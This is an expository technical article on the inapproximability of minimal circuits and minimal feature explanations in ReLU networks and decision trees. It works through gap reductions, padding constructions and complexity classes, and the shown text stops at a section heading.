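# Inapproximability of minimal circuits and minimal explanations in neural networks

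## What are minimal circuits and minimal explanations, and what would it mean to approximate them?

A minimal explanation of a neural network's decision is a smallest set of input features, such as pixels or words, that suffices to fix that decision. A minimal circuit is a smallest set of the network's internal parts that suffices to produce its output. Interpretability researchers, who study why neural networks behave as they do, prefer small sets because they are easier to understand. A circuit of ten thousand neurons, for example, may be hardly easier to follow than the whole network. Finding a smallest set is computationally hard, but an approximation, meaning a set that is nearly the smallest, would serve most purposes just as well. It therefore matters whether an efficient algorithm can find one.

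### One network, two searches

A multilayer perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, passes numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function. Most of the theory concerns the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

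Take a network with three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each either 0 or 1, and three hidden neurons: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x3) and h3 = ReLU(x2 − x3). The output neuron sums the hidden neurons, and the network predicts "yes" if the sum is at least 1. This happens exactly when at least two of the conditions x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 hold. On the input (1, 1, 0), all three conditions hold, every hidden neuron has the value 1, and the sum is 3.

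Holding x1 and x2 at 1 fixes this prediction, whatever the value of x3. Holding x1 alone does not, since x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 would change the answer to "no", and the other two features fail on their own in the same way. The smallest explanation therefore has two features. However, a single hidden neuron is enough to reproduce the output on this input, since the sum is still 1 when h2 and h3 are set to zero.

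### What happens to the features left out

The count of two assumed that the remaining feature could take any value, which is only one option. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they treat the features outside the explanation. Each method keeps a subset S of the n features of an input x at their values in x. S is an explanation, or sufficient reason, if the network f still predicts the same class under the method's treatment of the other features.

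Under baseline sufficiency, the features outside S take fixed replacement values. With zeros as the baseline, x1 alone explains the prediction on (1, 1, 0), because the network still outputs "yes" on (1, 0, 0). Changing the baseline can change the size of the smallest explanation. With (0, 0, 1), no single feature is enough and the minimum goes back up to two. With (1, 0, 0), which the network already classifies as "yes", the empty set is enough. Some settings have a natural baseline, such as the mask token that stands in for a missing word in the training of many language models.

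A set of features S is probabilistically sufficient if the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features are drawn at random from a stated distribution, conditional on the values in S. If x2 and x3 are fair coin flips, holding x1 at 1 preserves the "yes" with probability 3/4, so x1 alone is sufficient for δ = 0.25 but not for δ = 0.1.

A set of features S is robustly sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every allowed value of the other features. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this version for networks with binary inputs, where the other features can take any combination of zeros and ones. Bassan and colleagues allow continuous inputs and restrict the changes to a ball of chosen radius around x. The robust version is the natural one for safety-critical uses, where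 a single counterexample may matter. Filling in the other features with a baseline or a random draw can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, and Bassan and colleagues warn that the network's output on such an input may be misleading about whether S is sufficient.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons together with the connections among them. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the network's output with everything else removed. A sufficient circuit is local if it does this on given inputs, and global if it does this on all possible inputs.

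In the small network, a local sufficient circuit can be much smaller than a global one. On (1, 1, 0), any one of the three hidden neurons is a local sufficient circuit, not counting the input and output neurons. A global circuit needs all three, because the "yes" depends on h2 alone for (1, 0, 0), on h3 alone for (0, 1, 0), and on h1 alone for (1, 1, 1). Someone who tested the circuit {h1} only on (1, 1, 0) would find no errors, even though it lacks two of the three hidden neurons needed to work on every input.

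Neurons are the smallest circuit units in common use. In larger models, researchers often use attention heads (the units that move information between positions in a text), convolutional filters, or the edges between such components. They also need a test of faithfulness, which means that the circuit's output agrees with the full network's. The test may require identical outputs, or only that some measure of their difference stay below a threshold.

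Removing a component means putting something in its place. Ablation sets its activation to zero or to another constant, often its average over a dataset. Critics object that zero is arbitrary and may be a value the neuron never takes in normal operation. Activation patching instead copies in the activation that the component has on another input. On (0, 0, 1) all three hidden neurons of the small network are at zero and the prediction is "no"; copy in the value that h1 has on (1, 1, 0) and it becomes "yes". The corresponding search is for the smallest set of components whose transplanted activations carry the prediction over. (Usage varies, and some authors say "patching" for ablation too.)

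We can also use ablation to search for the smallest set of components whose removal changes the output. On the input (1, 1, 0), that set contains all three hidden neurons, although any one of them is sufficient to preserve the output. Removing a small sufficient circuit therefore may not change the network's output.

### Four grades of minimality

Papers that promise a "minimal" circuit do not all promise the same thing. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose main business is finding circuits with the help of verification software, distinguish four grades and illustrate them on a toy network. It has two binary inputs and six components:

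v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0.

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1, so two equal terms cancel. The output is the XOR of all six components. Since v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 contributes nothing, the whole network computes x2. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of the components it keeps equals x2 on all four inputs.

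A quasi-minimal circuit is a faithful circuit with at least one known element whose removal makes it unfaithful. The other elements may or may not be necessary. Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits for neural networks because an efficient algorithm can find them. The set {v1, ..., v5} is an example because its XOR is x2, but the XOR of the remaining elements is 0 if v1 is removed.

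In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single element breaks faithfulness. For example, the circuit {v1, v2, v3} computes x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2. Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing either v2 or v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful by itself, so the locally minimal circuit contains two elements it doesn't need.

A circuit is subset-minimal if it is faithful and none of its proper subsets is. The circuit {v2, v4} is an example. Its XOR is x1 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x2 = x2, while v2 alone gives x1, v4 alone gives x1 ⊕ x2, and the empty set gives 0. But {v2, v4} is not the smallest faithful circuit. The minimum is {v1}, which has one element, and the only smaller circuit is the empty one, which outputs 0.

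In their published example, Hadad and colleagues incorrectly describe v1 as the only essential component of {v1, ..., v5} and conclude that the set meets no stricter grade than quasi-minimality. Dropping v2 or its twin v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2, and dropping v4 or its twin v5 leaves x1, so all five components are breaking points and the set is also locally minimal. A circuit that is only quasi-minimal has to include v6. One example is {v1, v6}, where v1 is essential but v6 can be removed.

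Counting all the subsets makes the order of the grades plain. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful.

| Grade | Condition on a faithful circuit | Faithful circuits that meet it | Largest such circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one known element breaks it | 16 | 6 elements |
| Locally minimal | removing any single element breaks it | 8 | 5 elements |
| Subset-minimal | no proper subset is faithful | 5 | 2 elements |
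| Minimum | no faithful circuit is smaller | 1 | 1 element |

A locally minimal circuit can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest circuit. Hadad and colleagues show this with a ReLU network on inputs between 0 and 1. One hidden unit passes on x unchanged, and m further pairs of units each contribute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), so the network outputs x. Removing one unit from a pair leaves its partner uncancelled, and removing the first unit makes the output 0. All 2m + 1 hidden units therefore form a locally minimal circuit, even though the first unit alone also computes x.

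This can happen only because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v2 to {v1} does. If adding components never broke faithfulness, local and subset-minimality would coincide. Whenever a proper subset of a circuit was faithful, one could add back all but one of the missing components and still have a faithful circuit, which local minimality rules out. The two notions do coincide for robust explanations, since fixing more features only narrows the cases in which the prediction has to hold.

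A subset-minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. For example, two ReLU neurons are enough to build a network that outputs "yes" if x1 = 1 or if x2, ..., xn are all 1. When every input feature is 1, x1 alone is a robust explanation. The other n − 1 features also form a robust explanation, and it is subset-minimal because if any of them is released, that feature and x1 could both be 0. An algorithm that deletes features one at a time, starting with x1, therefore stops with n − 1 features when one would have been enough.

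### What "nearly smallest" means

The usual measure of such a shortfall is the approximation ratio, the size of the set found divided by the size of the minimum. An algorithm guarantees a ratio r if its ratio is at most r on every instance. In the last example, the deletion algorithm has a ratio of n − 1. The additive error is the difference between the two sizes. An additive guarantee of 5 would be excellent where the minimum has 500 elements but poor where it has two.

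Some hard problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS, which makes it possible to get as close to the minimum as one likes. For every ratio above 1, a PTAS supplies an algorithm that achieves that ratio in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The power may grow as the ratio shrinks. For example, the algorithm might take n² steps for a ratio of 1.5, n¹⁰ for 1.1 and n¹⁰⁰ for 1.01. These are all polynomial, but they soon become too slow to use. A proof that a problem has no PTAS shows that some constant ratio above 1 can't be achieved in polynomial time. The proof need not identify that ratio, and a ratio of 2, or even 1.01, may still be achievable.

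Other theorems exclude far larger ratios. The full set of n features is always a sufficient explanation, so an algorithm that ignores the network and returns every feature has a ratio of at most n (provided the minimum is not the empty set). A theorem that excludes n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0 comes close to this bound, since it excludes both n^0.9 and n^0.99. For a small image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, n^0.9 is about 403 and n^0.99 is about 733, compared with 784 for returning the whole image. These figures only illustrate the scale, since the theorem concerns growing n and not any particular image size.

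Such a theorem leaves room only for weak guarantees. For baseline explanations, one can try every set of up to k features. If none works, the minimum has at least k + 1 features, so returning all n gives a ratio of at most n/(k + 1). For fixed k this takes polynomial time, roughly n^k runs of the network, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, because dividing n by a constant doesn't lower its exponent. Bassan and colleagues state a theorem of this strength for baseline and probabilistic explanations, and a weaker bound of n^(1/2−ε) for robust ones. For the same 784 pixels, the square root is 28. Proofs of such results typically use a gap reduction, which translates a hard yes/no problem into instances whose minimum is small if the answer is yes and large if it is no.

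### How hard it is to check an answer

Complexity theory usually starts from the yes/no question of whether there is a sufficient set with at most k elements. If that question is hard, finding the smallest set is hard too, because comparing the smallest set's size with k would answer it. The difficulty depends a good deal on how hard it is to check a proposed set.

The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time by checking a proposed solution, even if no one knows how to find that solution. Baseline explanations belong to NP because checking one takes a single run of the network on the mixed input. Local circuits also belong to NP because checking one only requires running the circuit on the given input and comparing its output with the network's.

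A robust explanation is harder to check. If it leaves out 100 binary features, there are 2^100 ways to fill them in, and the prediction must stay the same for all of them. One assignment that changes the prediction refutes the explanation, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such assignment exists. Barceló and colleagues show that this check alone is complete for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The full search problem is to decide whether there is a set of features such that, for all values of the remaining features, the prediction stays the same. Problems of this "there is ... such that for all ..." form make up Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is equivalent to NP with an oracle that answers NP questions in one step. The search for a global circuit has the same form, except that "for all" ranges over inputs. Adolfi and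 colleagues prove that this search is complete for Σ2P, while the local version is complete for NP.

Checking a probabilistic explanation means computing what share of the possible assignments preserves the prediction, so a single counterexample no longer rules the explanation out. The class PP covers counting questions like this, such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a condition, and NP^PP is NP with an oracle for PP. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Bassan and colleagues classify the search for a minimum explanation as NP-complete in the baseline version, Σ2P-complete in the robust version and NP^PP-hard in the probabilistic version.

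The difference between NP and Σ2P matters in practice. Engineers have spent decades developing solvers for satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, and these often handle large instances. Any search problem in NP can be efficiently translated into satisfiability and given to such a solver. A Σ2P-complete search problem has no efficient translation into satisfiability unless the two classes are equal, which few theorists expect.

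These results assume that P differs from NP, which no one has proved. If the two were equal, all of Σ2P would also fall into P, and an efficient algorithm could find smallest circuits. Some results about circuits concern networks whose depth or other dimensions stay small. These rely on a related conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which says roughly that the exponential part of the running time cannot always be confined to such dimensions. Theorists regard both conjectures as very likely true. The results also concern the worst case, so a hardness proof shows that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds on every network, but trained networks could be easier. Bassan and colleagues say their theorems do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis as the right place to begin, arguing that too little is known about trained networks to justify more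 favourable assumptions.

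## How can one prove that even a nearly smallest explanation is hard to find?

A proof that the smallest explanation is hard to find may leave approximation wide open. To show that baseline explanations are NP-hard to minimise, Bassan and colleagues start from satisfiability, the question whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. They turn a formula φ on n variables into a classifier with n features that outputs

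φ(x) OR (x1 AND ... AND xn),

and ask for an explanation of its "yes" on the all-ones input, with zeros as the baseline. (They assume that φ is false when every variable is true, since otherwise it is plainly satisfiable.) If φ is satisfiable, some set of at most n − 1 features is sufficient. If it isn't, only the full set of n is. An algorithm that always finds the minimum would therefore decide satisfiability. But for n = 1,000 the two cases may differ by a single feature, 999 against 1,000, and an algorithm that is allowed to be 1% off could return 1,000 features in both.

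A gap reduction turns a formula into an instance whose smallest explanation has at most a features if the formula is satisfiable and at least b if it is not, where a < b. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below b/a returns fewer than b features in the first case and at least b in the second, so the size of its answer shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can have such a ratio.

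### Padding the formula

To widen the gap, we can give the AND its own features. Let φ be a formula on the variables y1, ..., yn that is false when all of them are 0. (If it were true there, it would be satisfiable and there would be nothing left to decide.) Add m padding features w1, ..., wm and define

F(y, w) = φ(y) OR (w1 AND ... AND wm).

On the all-ones input, F outputs 1 because every w is 1. With the all-zeros baseline, the features in a set S stay at 1 and the others become 0. The y-features in S therefore define an assignment for φ in which the variables in S are true and the rest are false. The AND is true only if S contains all m padding features. So S is a sufficient explanation exactly when its y-features satisfy φ or it contains every w.

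Take φ = (y1 OR y2) AND (NOT y1 OR NOT y2), which is true when exactly one variable is true, and let m be 3. The set {y1} is sufficient, since φ is true at (1, 0). The set {y1, y2} is not sufficient, because φ is false at (1, 1) and the w's are all 0. If we add two clauses that force y1 and y2 to be equal, φ becomes unsatisfiable and the smallest explanation is {w1, w2, w3}.

With ten variables and 1,000 padding features, the gap is much wider. If φ is satisfiable, the true variables of a satisfying assignment form an explanation of at most ten features. If φ is unsatisfiable, the y-features are useless and the smallest explanation is all 1,000 padding features. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 100 would return fewer than 1,000 features if φ is satisfiable and at least 1,000 if it is not, so counting them would decide whether φ is satisfiable.

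Even estimating the size of the smallest explanation within the same ratio is hard, because the proof needs only that estimate from the algorithm, not the features themselves. Someone who has an explanation with 1,000 features has no efficient general way to find out whether one with ten exists.

### How large a ratio the padding excludes

A computer can try all 1,024 assignments of ten variables, so the argument shows hardness only if the formula grows, and the padding must grow with it. Let m = n^c for some fixed whole number c. The construction then excludes every ratio below m/n = n^(c−1). The total number of features is N = n^c + n, which is barely more than n^c, so n is about N^(1/c) and the construction excludes ratios up to about N^(1−1/c). This limit is roughly the square root of N for c = 2 and N^0.9 for c = 10. The example above has c = 3 and N = 1,010, which gives 1,010^(2/3),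 or about 100.

This rules out a ratio of N^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, once c is chosen to be at least 2/ε. If φ is satisfiable, an algorithm with that ratio returns at most n · N^(1−ε) features. Since N is at most 2n^c, this is at most 2n^(c−1), which for n ≥ 3 is less than the n^c features needed when φ is unsatisfiable.

The exponent c must stay fixed as n grows, because the translation must run in polynomial time. Using 2^n padding features would widen the gap further, but just writing F down would take as long as trying every assignment.

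For a network of a given size, a larger gap requires a smaller formula. The table shows this trade-off for one million features.

| Variables in φ | Padding features | An algorithm decides φ if its ratio is below | As a power of N | Assignments to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 999 | N^0.50 | about 10^301 |
| 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 | N^0.67 | about 10^30 |
| 10 | 999,990 | 99,999 | N^0.83 | 1,024 |
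| 4 | 999,996 | 249,999 | N^0.90 | 16 |

An efficient algorithm that achieved a ratio of 900 on every million-feature network would solve every 1,000-variable formula, which would be astonishing. An algorithm with a ratio of 200,000 would solve four-variable formulas, which anyone can do by hand. The N^0.9 bound is therefore no evidence that an efficient algorithm can't achieve a ratio of 200,000 at a million features.

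### From the formula to a ReLU network

F is a logical formula, so it still has to be turned into a neural network. Barceló and colleagues showed how to convert any Boolean circuit, in polynomial time, into a ReLU network that gives the same output on every binary input. For F the conversion is short if φ is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. In the first layer, each clause gets a neuron that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For the clause (y1 OR NOT y2), that neuron is ReLU(y2 − y1). One more neuron, ReLU(w1 + ... + wm − (m − 1)), computes the AND of the padding features. In the second layer, one neuron subtracts the sum of the clause neurons from 1 and applies ReLU, so it is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. Another copies the padding neuron's value. The network predicts "yes" if these two neurons add up to at least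 1. If φ has 40 clauses, this network has 43 hidden neurons.

Replacing ones with zeros produces only binary inputs, on which the network and F agree. A set of features is therefore sufficient for the network exactly when it is sufficient for F, so the smallest sufficient set has the same size for both. The number of neurons the translation creates does not matter, because the approximation ratio compares numbers of features, and N has not changed. A translation that increased the number of features would weaken the bound, as happens in Bassan and colleagues' proof for robust explanations. For small circuits, the ratio compares numbers of neurons instead, which makes padding harder to use.

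### Random values in place of zeros

The construction relies on every feature outside S being 0. Suppose instead that these features are independent fair coin flips, and that a ten-variable formula has only one satisfying assignment, with five variables true and five false. If the explanation keeps the five true variables at 1, the other five are random, and they all come up 0 with probability only 1/32. The explanation cannot fix them at 0, because it can only keep features at their values in the input, which are all 1.

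*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald et al., 2019) avoids this problem by replacing each variable of φ with an AND of q fresh features, all set to 1 in the input. Keeping all q features fixes the variable at 1. If all q are left random, the variable is 1 only when every feature is 1, which has probability 2^(−q). An unfixed variable is therefore almost always 0 under a random completion, just as it was under the zero baseline.

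The padding also needs a few spare features to compensate for any that are left out. When one is left out, the AND of the w's is no longer certain to fail, because the missing feature equals 1 in half of the draws. With two left out, the AND still holds in a quarter of the draws.

The reliability of a set is the probability that the prediction stays the same after the random draw. For a formula with ten variables, seven fresh features per variable are enough to get a reliability of 90%. Each unfixed variable comes out as 1 with probability 1/128, so the probability that at least one does is at most 10/128, or about 8%. If φ is satisfiable, there is therefore an explanation with at most 10 × 7 = 70 features and a reliability of at least 92%.

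Now suppose we add 7,004 padding features. If φ is unsatisfiable, only the padding can produce a "yes". Any set of at most 7,000 features leaves at least four padding features random, and those four are all 1 with probability 1/16, so no such set is even 10% reliable. Since 7,000 is 100 times 70, an algorithm with an approximation ratio below 100 would again decide satisfiability.

In general, q is log2(n/δ) rounded up, where δ is the tolerated probability of a changed prediction. The remaining step is to choose the amount of padding. The small explanation has size k = nq, and M is the largest set size that must still fail when φ is unsatisfiable (70 and 7,000 in the example). To exclude a ratio of N^(1−α), M has to be larger than k · N^(1−α). N includes the padding, so it grows with M, but once M exceeds (2k)^(1/α), the product k · M^(1−α) is less than half of M. The other half covers what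 the remaining features contribute to N, provided that M is also large enough compared with k and the spare features.

For k = 70 and α = 1/2, the recipe gives M = 19,601 and 19,675 features in total. The square root of 19,675 is about 140, and 70 × 140 is well below 19,601. For α = 0.1, the recipe requires about 3 × 10^21 padding features. That number is still polynomial in n because α is fixed, but no network has that many inputs.

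The resulting theorem, which is also in the journal version, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021), holds for every required reliability strictly between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of N^(1−α) on classifiers with N binary features, for any α between 0 and 1. Shapley values, which score each feature by its average contribution over all possible subsets, are also hard to compute exactly in general, but Wäldchen and colleagues point to cases where efficient algorithms can approximate them.

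*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that uses an auxiliary problem with two sizes, k and m, where k is at most m. The answer must be "yes" if some set of at most k features is reliable enough, and "no" if no set of fewer than m features is. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. When k = m, this is the ordinary yes/no question about explanation size. The proof shows that the problem stays NP-hard even when m is far larger than k, and that a good approximation algorithm would solve it.

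Macdonald and colleagues measure precision differently, using the distortion, which is half the expected squared change in the classifier's score. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, this is half the probability that the prediction changes. A reliability of at least 90% is therefore equivalent to a distortion of at most 0.05, and the theorem applies to both measures.

### Does it help to be less precise?

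Part of the difficulty might seem to come from requiring exact probabilities. Deciding whether a set's reliability is at least 90% is PP-hard, but only because the true value may be extremely close to 90%. Nobody who wants an explanation cares whether its reliability is 90% or 89.9999%. Wäldchen and colleagues accept this objection and study a version with a gap between an upper and a lower threshold, where sets whose reliability falls between the two don't matter.

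Checking a given set then becomes easy. If the set is known to be either at least 90% reliable or less than 80% reliable, one can test which by drawing 220 random completions and comparing the share that preserve the prediction with 85%. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from the true mean, the test is wrong at most a third of the time, and repeating it makes errors as rare as one likes. For a probability gap of γ, the test needs 2 ln 3/γ² draws, however many features the classifier has. Narrowing the gap from ten percentage points to one raises the number of draws from 220 to about 22,000, which still takes little computation.

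The search for a small set moves from NP^PP to NP^BPP, so it still involves searching through the subsets but no longer requires counting. BPP contains the problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third.

This version is less demanding than usual for an approximation algorithm, which may return a set that reaches only the lower threshold, while the ratio compares its size with that of the smallest set that reaches the upper one. The theorem still excludes the same ratio, N^(1−α), for any pair of thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. The ten-variable example already has this form, since the small explanation is 92% reliable and the sets that fail are less than 10% reliable.

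The thresholds can be moved further apart with little change to the construction. Raising the upper threshold from 90% to 99.9999% takes 24 fresh features per variable instead of seven, so the small explanation has up to 240 features. Reducing the lower threshold from 10% to one in a million takes 20 spare padding features instead of four. With 24,020 padding features in all, the ratio is still 100.

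Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, puts the two gaps into one statement. For every ε > 0 and a classifier with N features, it is NP-hard to tell these two situations apart:

- some set of at most N^ε features has a reliability of at least 1 − ε;
- no set with fewer than N − N^ε features has a reliability of even ε.

Suppose there are 10,000 features and ε = 1/4. In one case, some set of ten features preserves the prediction at least 75% of the time. In the other, any set that preserves it at least 25% of the time contains at least 9,990 features.

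Kozachinskiy's version of the proof also shows where each gap comes from. The fresh features produce the gap in precision. If φ is satisfiable, fixing the right fresh features makes φ true in nearly every random completion, and if φ is unsatisfiable, it is never true, whichever features are fixed. The number of fixed features does not yet matter at this stage. The padding then turns the difference in precision into a difference in size. Kozachinskiy proves the same double gap for decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

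Relaxing precision therefore does not make the search tractable. It can still make the explanations smaller, which was the reason for relaxing it. In image classification, altering a small region is often enough to flip the prediction, so an explanation that must withstand every alteration has to cover much of the image, however small the object is. An explanation that is allowed to fail under some alterations can cover less. But knowing that a small explanation may exist is of limited use when no efficient method is guaranteed to find one even roughly that small.

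The proof depends on the fact that keeping more features can lower the reliability, as adding y2 to y1 did in the padding example. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a picture that contains both a cat and a dog. The pixels that cover the cat support the prediction "cat", and adding the pixels that cover the dog weakens that support. Such conflicts allow the construction to encode negated variables. Without negations, satisfiability would be trivial, because setting every variable to true would satisfy any satisfiable formula.

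### How far the hard cases reach

Many practical explanation methods estimate reliability by random sampling and look for small sets of features with high estimated reliability, so they face the same problem. Anchors, for instance, looks for a condition on the input that nearly guarantees the prediction and applies to as many inputs as possible. If the condition fixes some binary features and the inputs are uniformly random, each additional fixed feature halves the share of inputs to which the condition applies, so the condition that applies to the most inputs is the one that fixes the fewest features. However, Anchors normally samples variations near the given input rather than uniformly random inputs, and for many such distributions Wäldchen and colleagues only conjecture that the hardness carries over.

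Their choice of uniform random values is open to the objection that random pixels look nothing like photographs. They reply with the example of a faulty boat detector that responds to water. If every replacement image shows a boat on water, keeping only the boat's pixels always preserves the prediction, so the detector looks sound. Uniform noise removes the correlation between boats and water, which reveals that the detector relies on water. This is a good reason to want an explanation under uniform noise, but it does not make the theorem apply to realistic images. Bassan and colleagues add that hardness under the uniform distribution carries over to any family of distributions that includes it, but this helps only if the algorithm must handle the whole family.

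At the other extreme, a distribution can consist of a single point, so random replacement becomes replacement with a fixed baseline. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses this to prove that even a subset-minimal explanation is hard to find when the distribution is made up of data points. If the input is all ones and the only data point is all zeros, a subset-minimal explanation contains every feature exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

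The hard cases need only a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, according to Wäldchen and colleagues, and Macdonald and colleagues note that the number of neurons stays polynomial. A limit on depth or weight size would therefore exclude these networks only if it were so strict that it defeated the purpose of using neural networks.

The 2019 preprint stresses that the analysis is worst-case and that people regularly solve NP-hard optimisation problems in practice, while the 2021 article concludes that practical guarantees are infeasible as long as networks can represent arbitrary logical functions. The preprint's wording fits the theorem better, since the proof does not rule out showing that an explanation of one particular network is close to the minimum.

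Both versions propose further restrictions as the way to move beyond heuristics. The article suggests basing them on the structure of the network's training data, but says this structure is not yet understood well enough to use. Another possibility is to restrict the type of model. The proof needs a classifier that can express an arbitrary formula, which a linear model cannot do. As *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) observes, the theorem therefore leaves room for efficient algorithms for linear models.

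## Does the hardness depend on the kind of explanation or the kind of model?

The hardness depends on both the kind of explanation and the kind of model. For ReLU networks, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find an explanation close in size to the smallest, however the explanation treats the features left out. For a single linear unit, the smallest explanation is easy to find. For decision trees, the smallest baseline explanation is easy to find, the smallest robust one is easy to approximate, and the smallest probabilistic one is about as hard to approximate as it is for a ReLU network.

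### Baseline and random values in a network

Bassan and colleagues state that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest baseline or probabilistic explanation of a ReLU network with n features within a ratio of n^(1−ε). In their appendix, they restate this theorem with the weaker ratio n^(1/2−ε), but return to n^(1−ε) in the lemmas below it. For probabilistic explanations the stronger ratio is correct, because the theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues for logical formulas carries over to networks.

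The proof for baseline explanations has a flaw. It starts from Max-Clique, the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, where a clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. Max-Clique is NP-hard to approximate within n^(1−ε). Bassan and colleagues give each vertex a feature and build a network that outputs "yes" unless two unjoined vertices both have the value 1. The input is all zeros and the baseline is all ones, so features left out of the explanation become 1, and the prediction stays the same exactly when their vertices form a clique. The smallest explanation therefore consists of the features for all vertices outside the largest clique.

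This shows that the exact minimum is hard to find, but the inapproximability ratio for cliques does not carry over to explanations. Suppose a graph has 10,000 vertices and its largest clique has either 1,000 or 10 of them. These clique sizes differ by a factor of 100, but the corresponding smallest explanations have 9,000 and 9,990 features, which differ by a factor of only 1.11.

A ratio of 2 is easy to achieve on these networks. An explanation has to contain at least one vertex from every unjoined pair, so the standard algorithm for vertex cover (the problem of touching every edge of a graph with as few vertices as possible) applies. It goes through the pairs in any order and adds both vertices whenever neither is in the set yet. The added pairs do not overlap, and every explanation contains at least one vertex from each, so the resulting set is at most twice the minimum size. The Max-Clique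 reduction therefore can't exclude any ratio of 2 or more. The theorem is still true for baseline explanations, because the padding construction proves it.

### Robust explanations and Umans's problem

For robust explanations, Bassan and colleagues start from the shortest implicant core problem, which concerns formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals (variables or negated variables). An implicant is a set of literals that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. Given a DNF formula and an implicant X, the problem is to find the smallest subset of X that is still an implicant.

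In the formula (a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND c), with X = {a, b, c}, the subset {b, c} is an implicant because it makes the third term true. The subset {a} is also an implicant, although no term consists of a alone. Confirming this takes two cases, because the first term holds if b is true and the second holds if b is false. The shortest core therefore has one literal.

Checking whether even the empty set is an implicant of a DNF formula is coNP-complete, because it means deciding whether the formula is true under every assignment. Checking a robust explanation is just as hard, even for a network with one hidden layer, because such a network can represent any DNF formula with one neuron per term.

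Christopher Umans proved in 1999 that the shortest core is Σ2P-hard to approximate within n^δ for some constant δ > 0. His proof used dispersers, which are graphs in which every large set of vertices on one side has neighbours almost everywhere on the other. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, report that better dispersers later raised the exponent to 1 − ε, which is optimal because returning X itself gives a ratio of at most n. Umans (1999), in *On the Complexity and Inapproximability of Shortest Implicant Problems*, concluded that trivial approximations are also close to the best possible for shortest implicants that need not come from a given X.

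The exponent halves when the result is carried over to networks. An explanation may fix any feature of the input, whereas a core may use only literals from X. To make the other features useless, Barceló and colleagues have the network compute an AND of many copies of the formula, which share the variables in X but have separate versions of every other variable. If an explanation is too small to fix one of these separate variables in every copy, some copy has all of them free, so the part of the explanation inside X must be an implicant by itself.

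These copies can turn 1,000 variables into a million features. The excluded ratio stays near 1,000, which is only the square root of the number of features, and this explains the n^(1/2−ε) of Bassan and colleagues. They use k + 1 copies, where k is the size of the explanation sought. But an approximation algorithm may return more than k features, and these could touch all k + 1 copies. Using n + 1 copies avoids this problem and still gives at most n² features.

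### Are robust explanations easier to approximate?

The smaller exponent might suggest that a ratio of about √n is within reach for robust explanations. A simpler use of copies shows that it isn't. Let ψ be a formula on r variables that is true when all of them are 1, and define

F = v AND ψ(z¹) AND ... AND ψ(zᵐ),

where v is a single feature and each zʲ is a fresh set of r features. On the all-ones input F is 1. If ψ is true under every assignment, {v} is a robust explanation. If ψ is false under some assignment, an explanation needs v and at least one feature from each copy, because any untouched copy could take the values that make it false.

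With r = 10 and m = 1,000, there are 10,001 features, and the smallest explanation has either one feature or at least 1,001. As with padding, letting m grow as a high enough fixed power of r rules out an approximation factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0. Unless P = NP, polynomial-time algorithms therefore cannot approximate robust explanations any better than baseline explanations.

Umans's problem is needed to prove hardness that remains even with a fast satisfiability solver. The formula F would be easy with such a solver, since one call is enough to determine whether ψ can be false. Bassan and colleagues prove Σ2P-hardness, so even a polynomial-time algorithm with a perfect solver cannot achieve their ratio unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect. For n = 1,000,000, this ratio is a little under 1,000. No such theorem is possible for baseline explanations, because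 an algorithm with a perfect solver could find the exact minimum.

### Real-valued features

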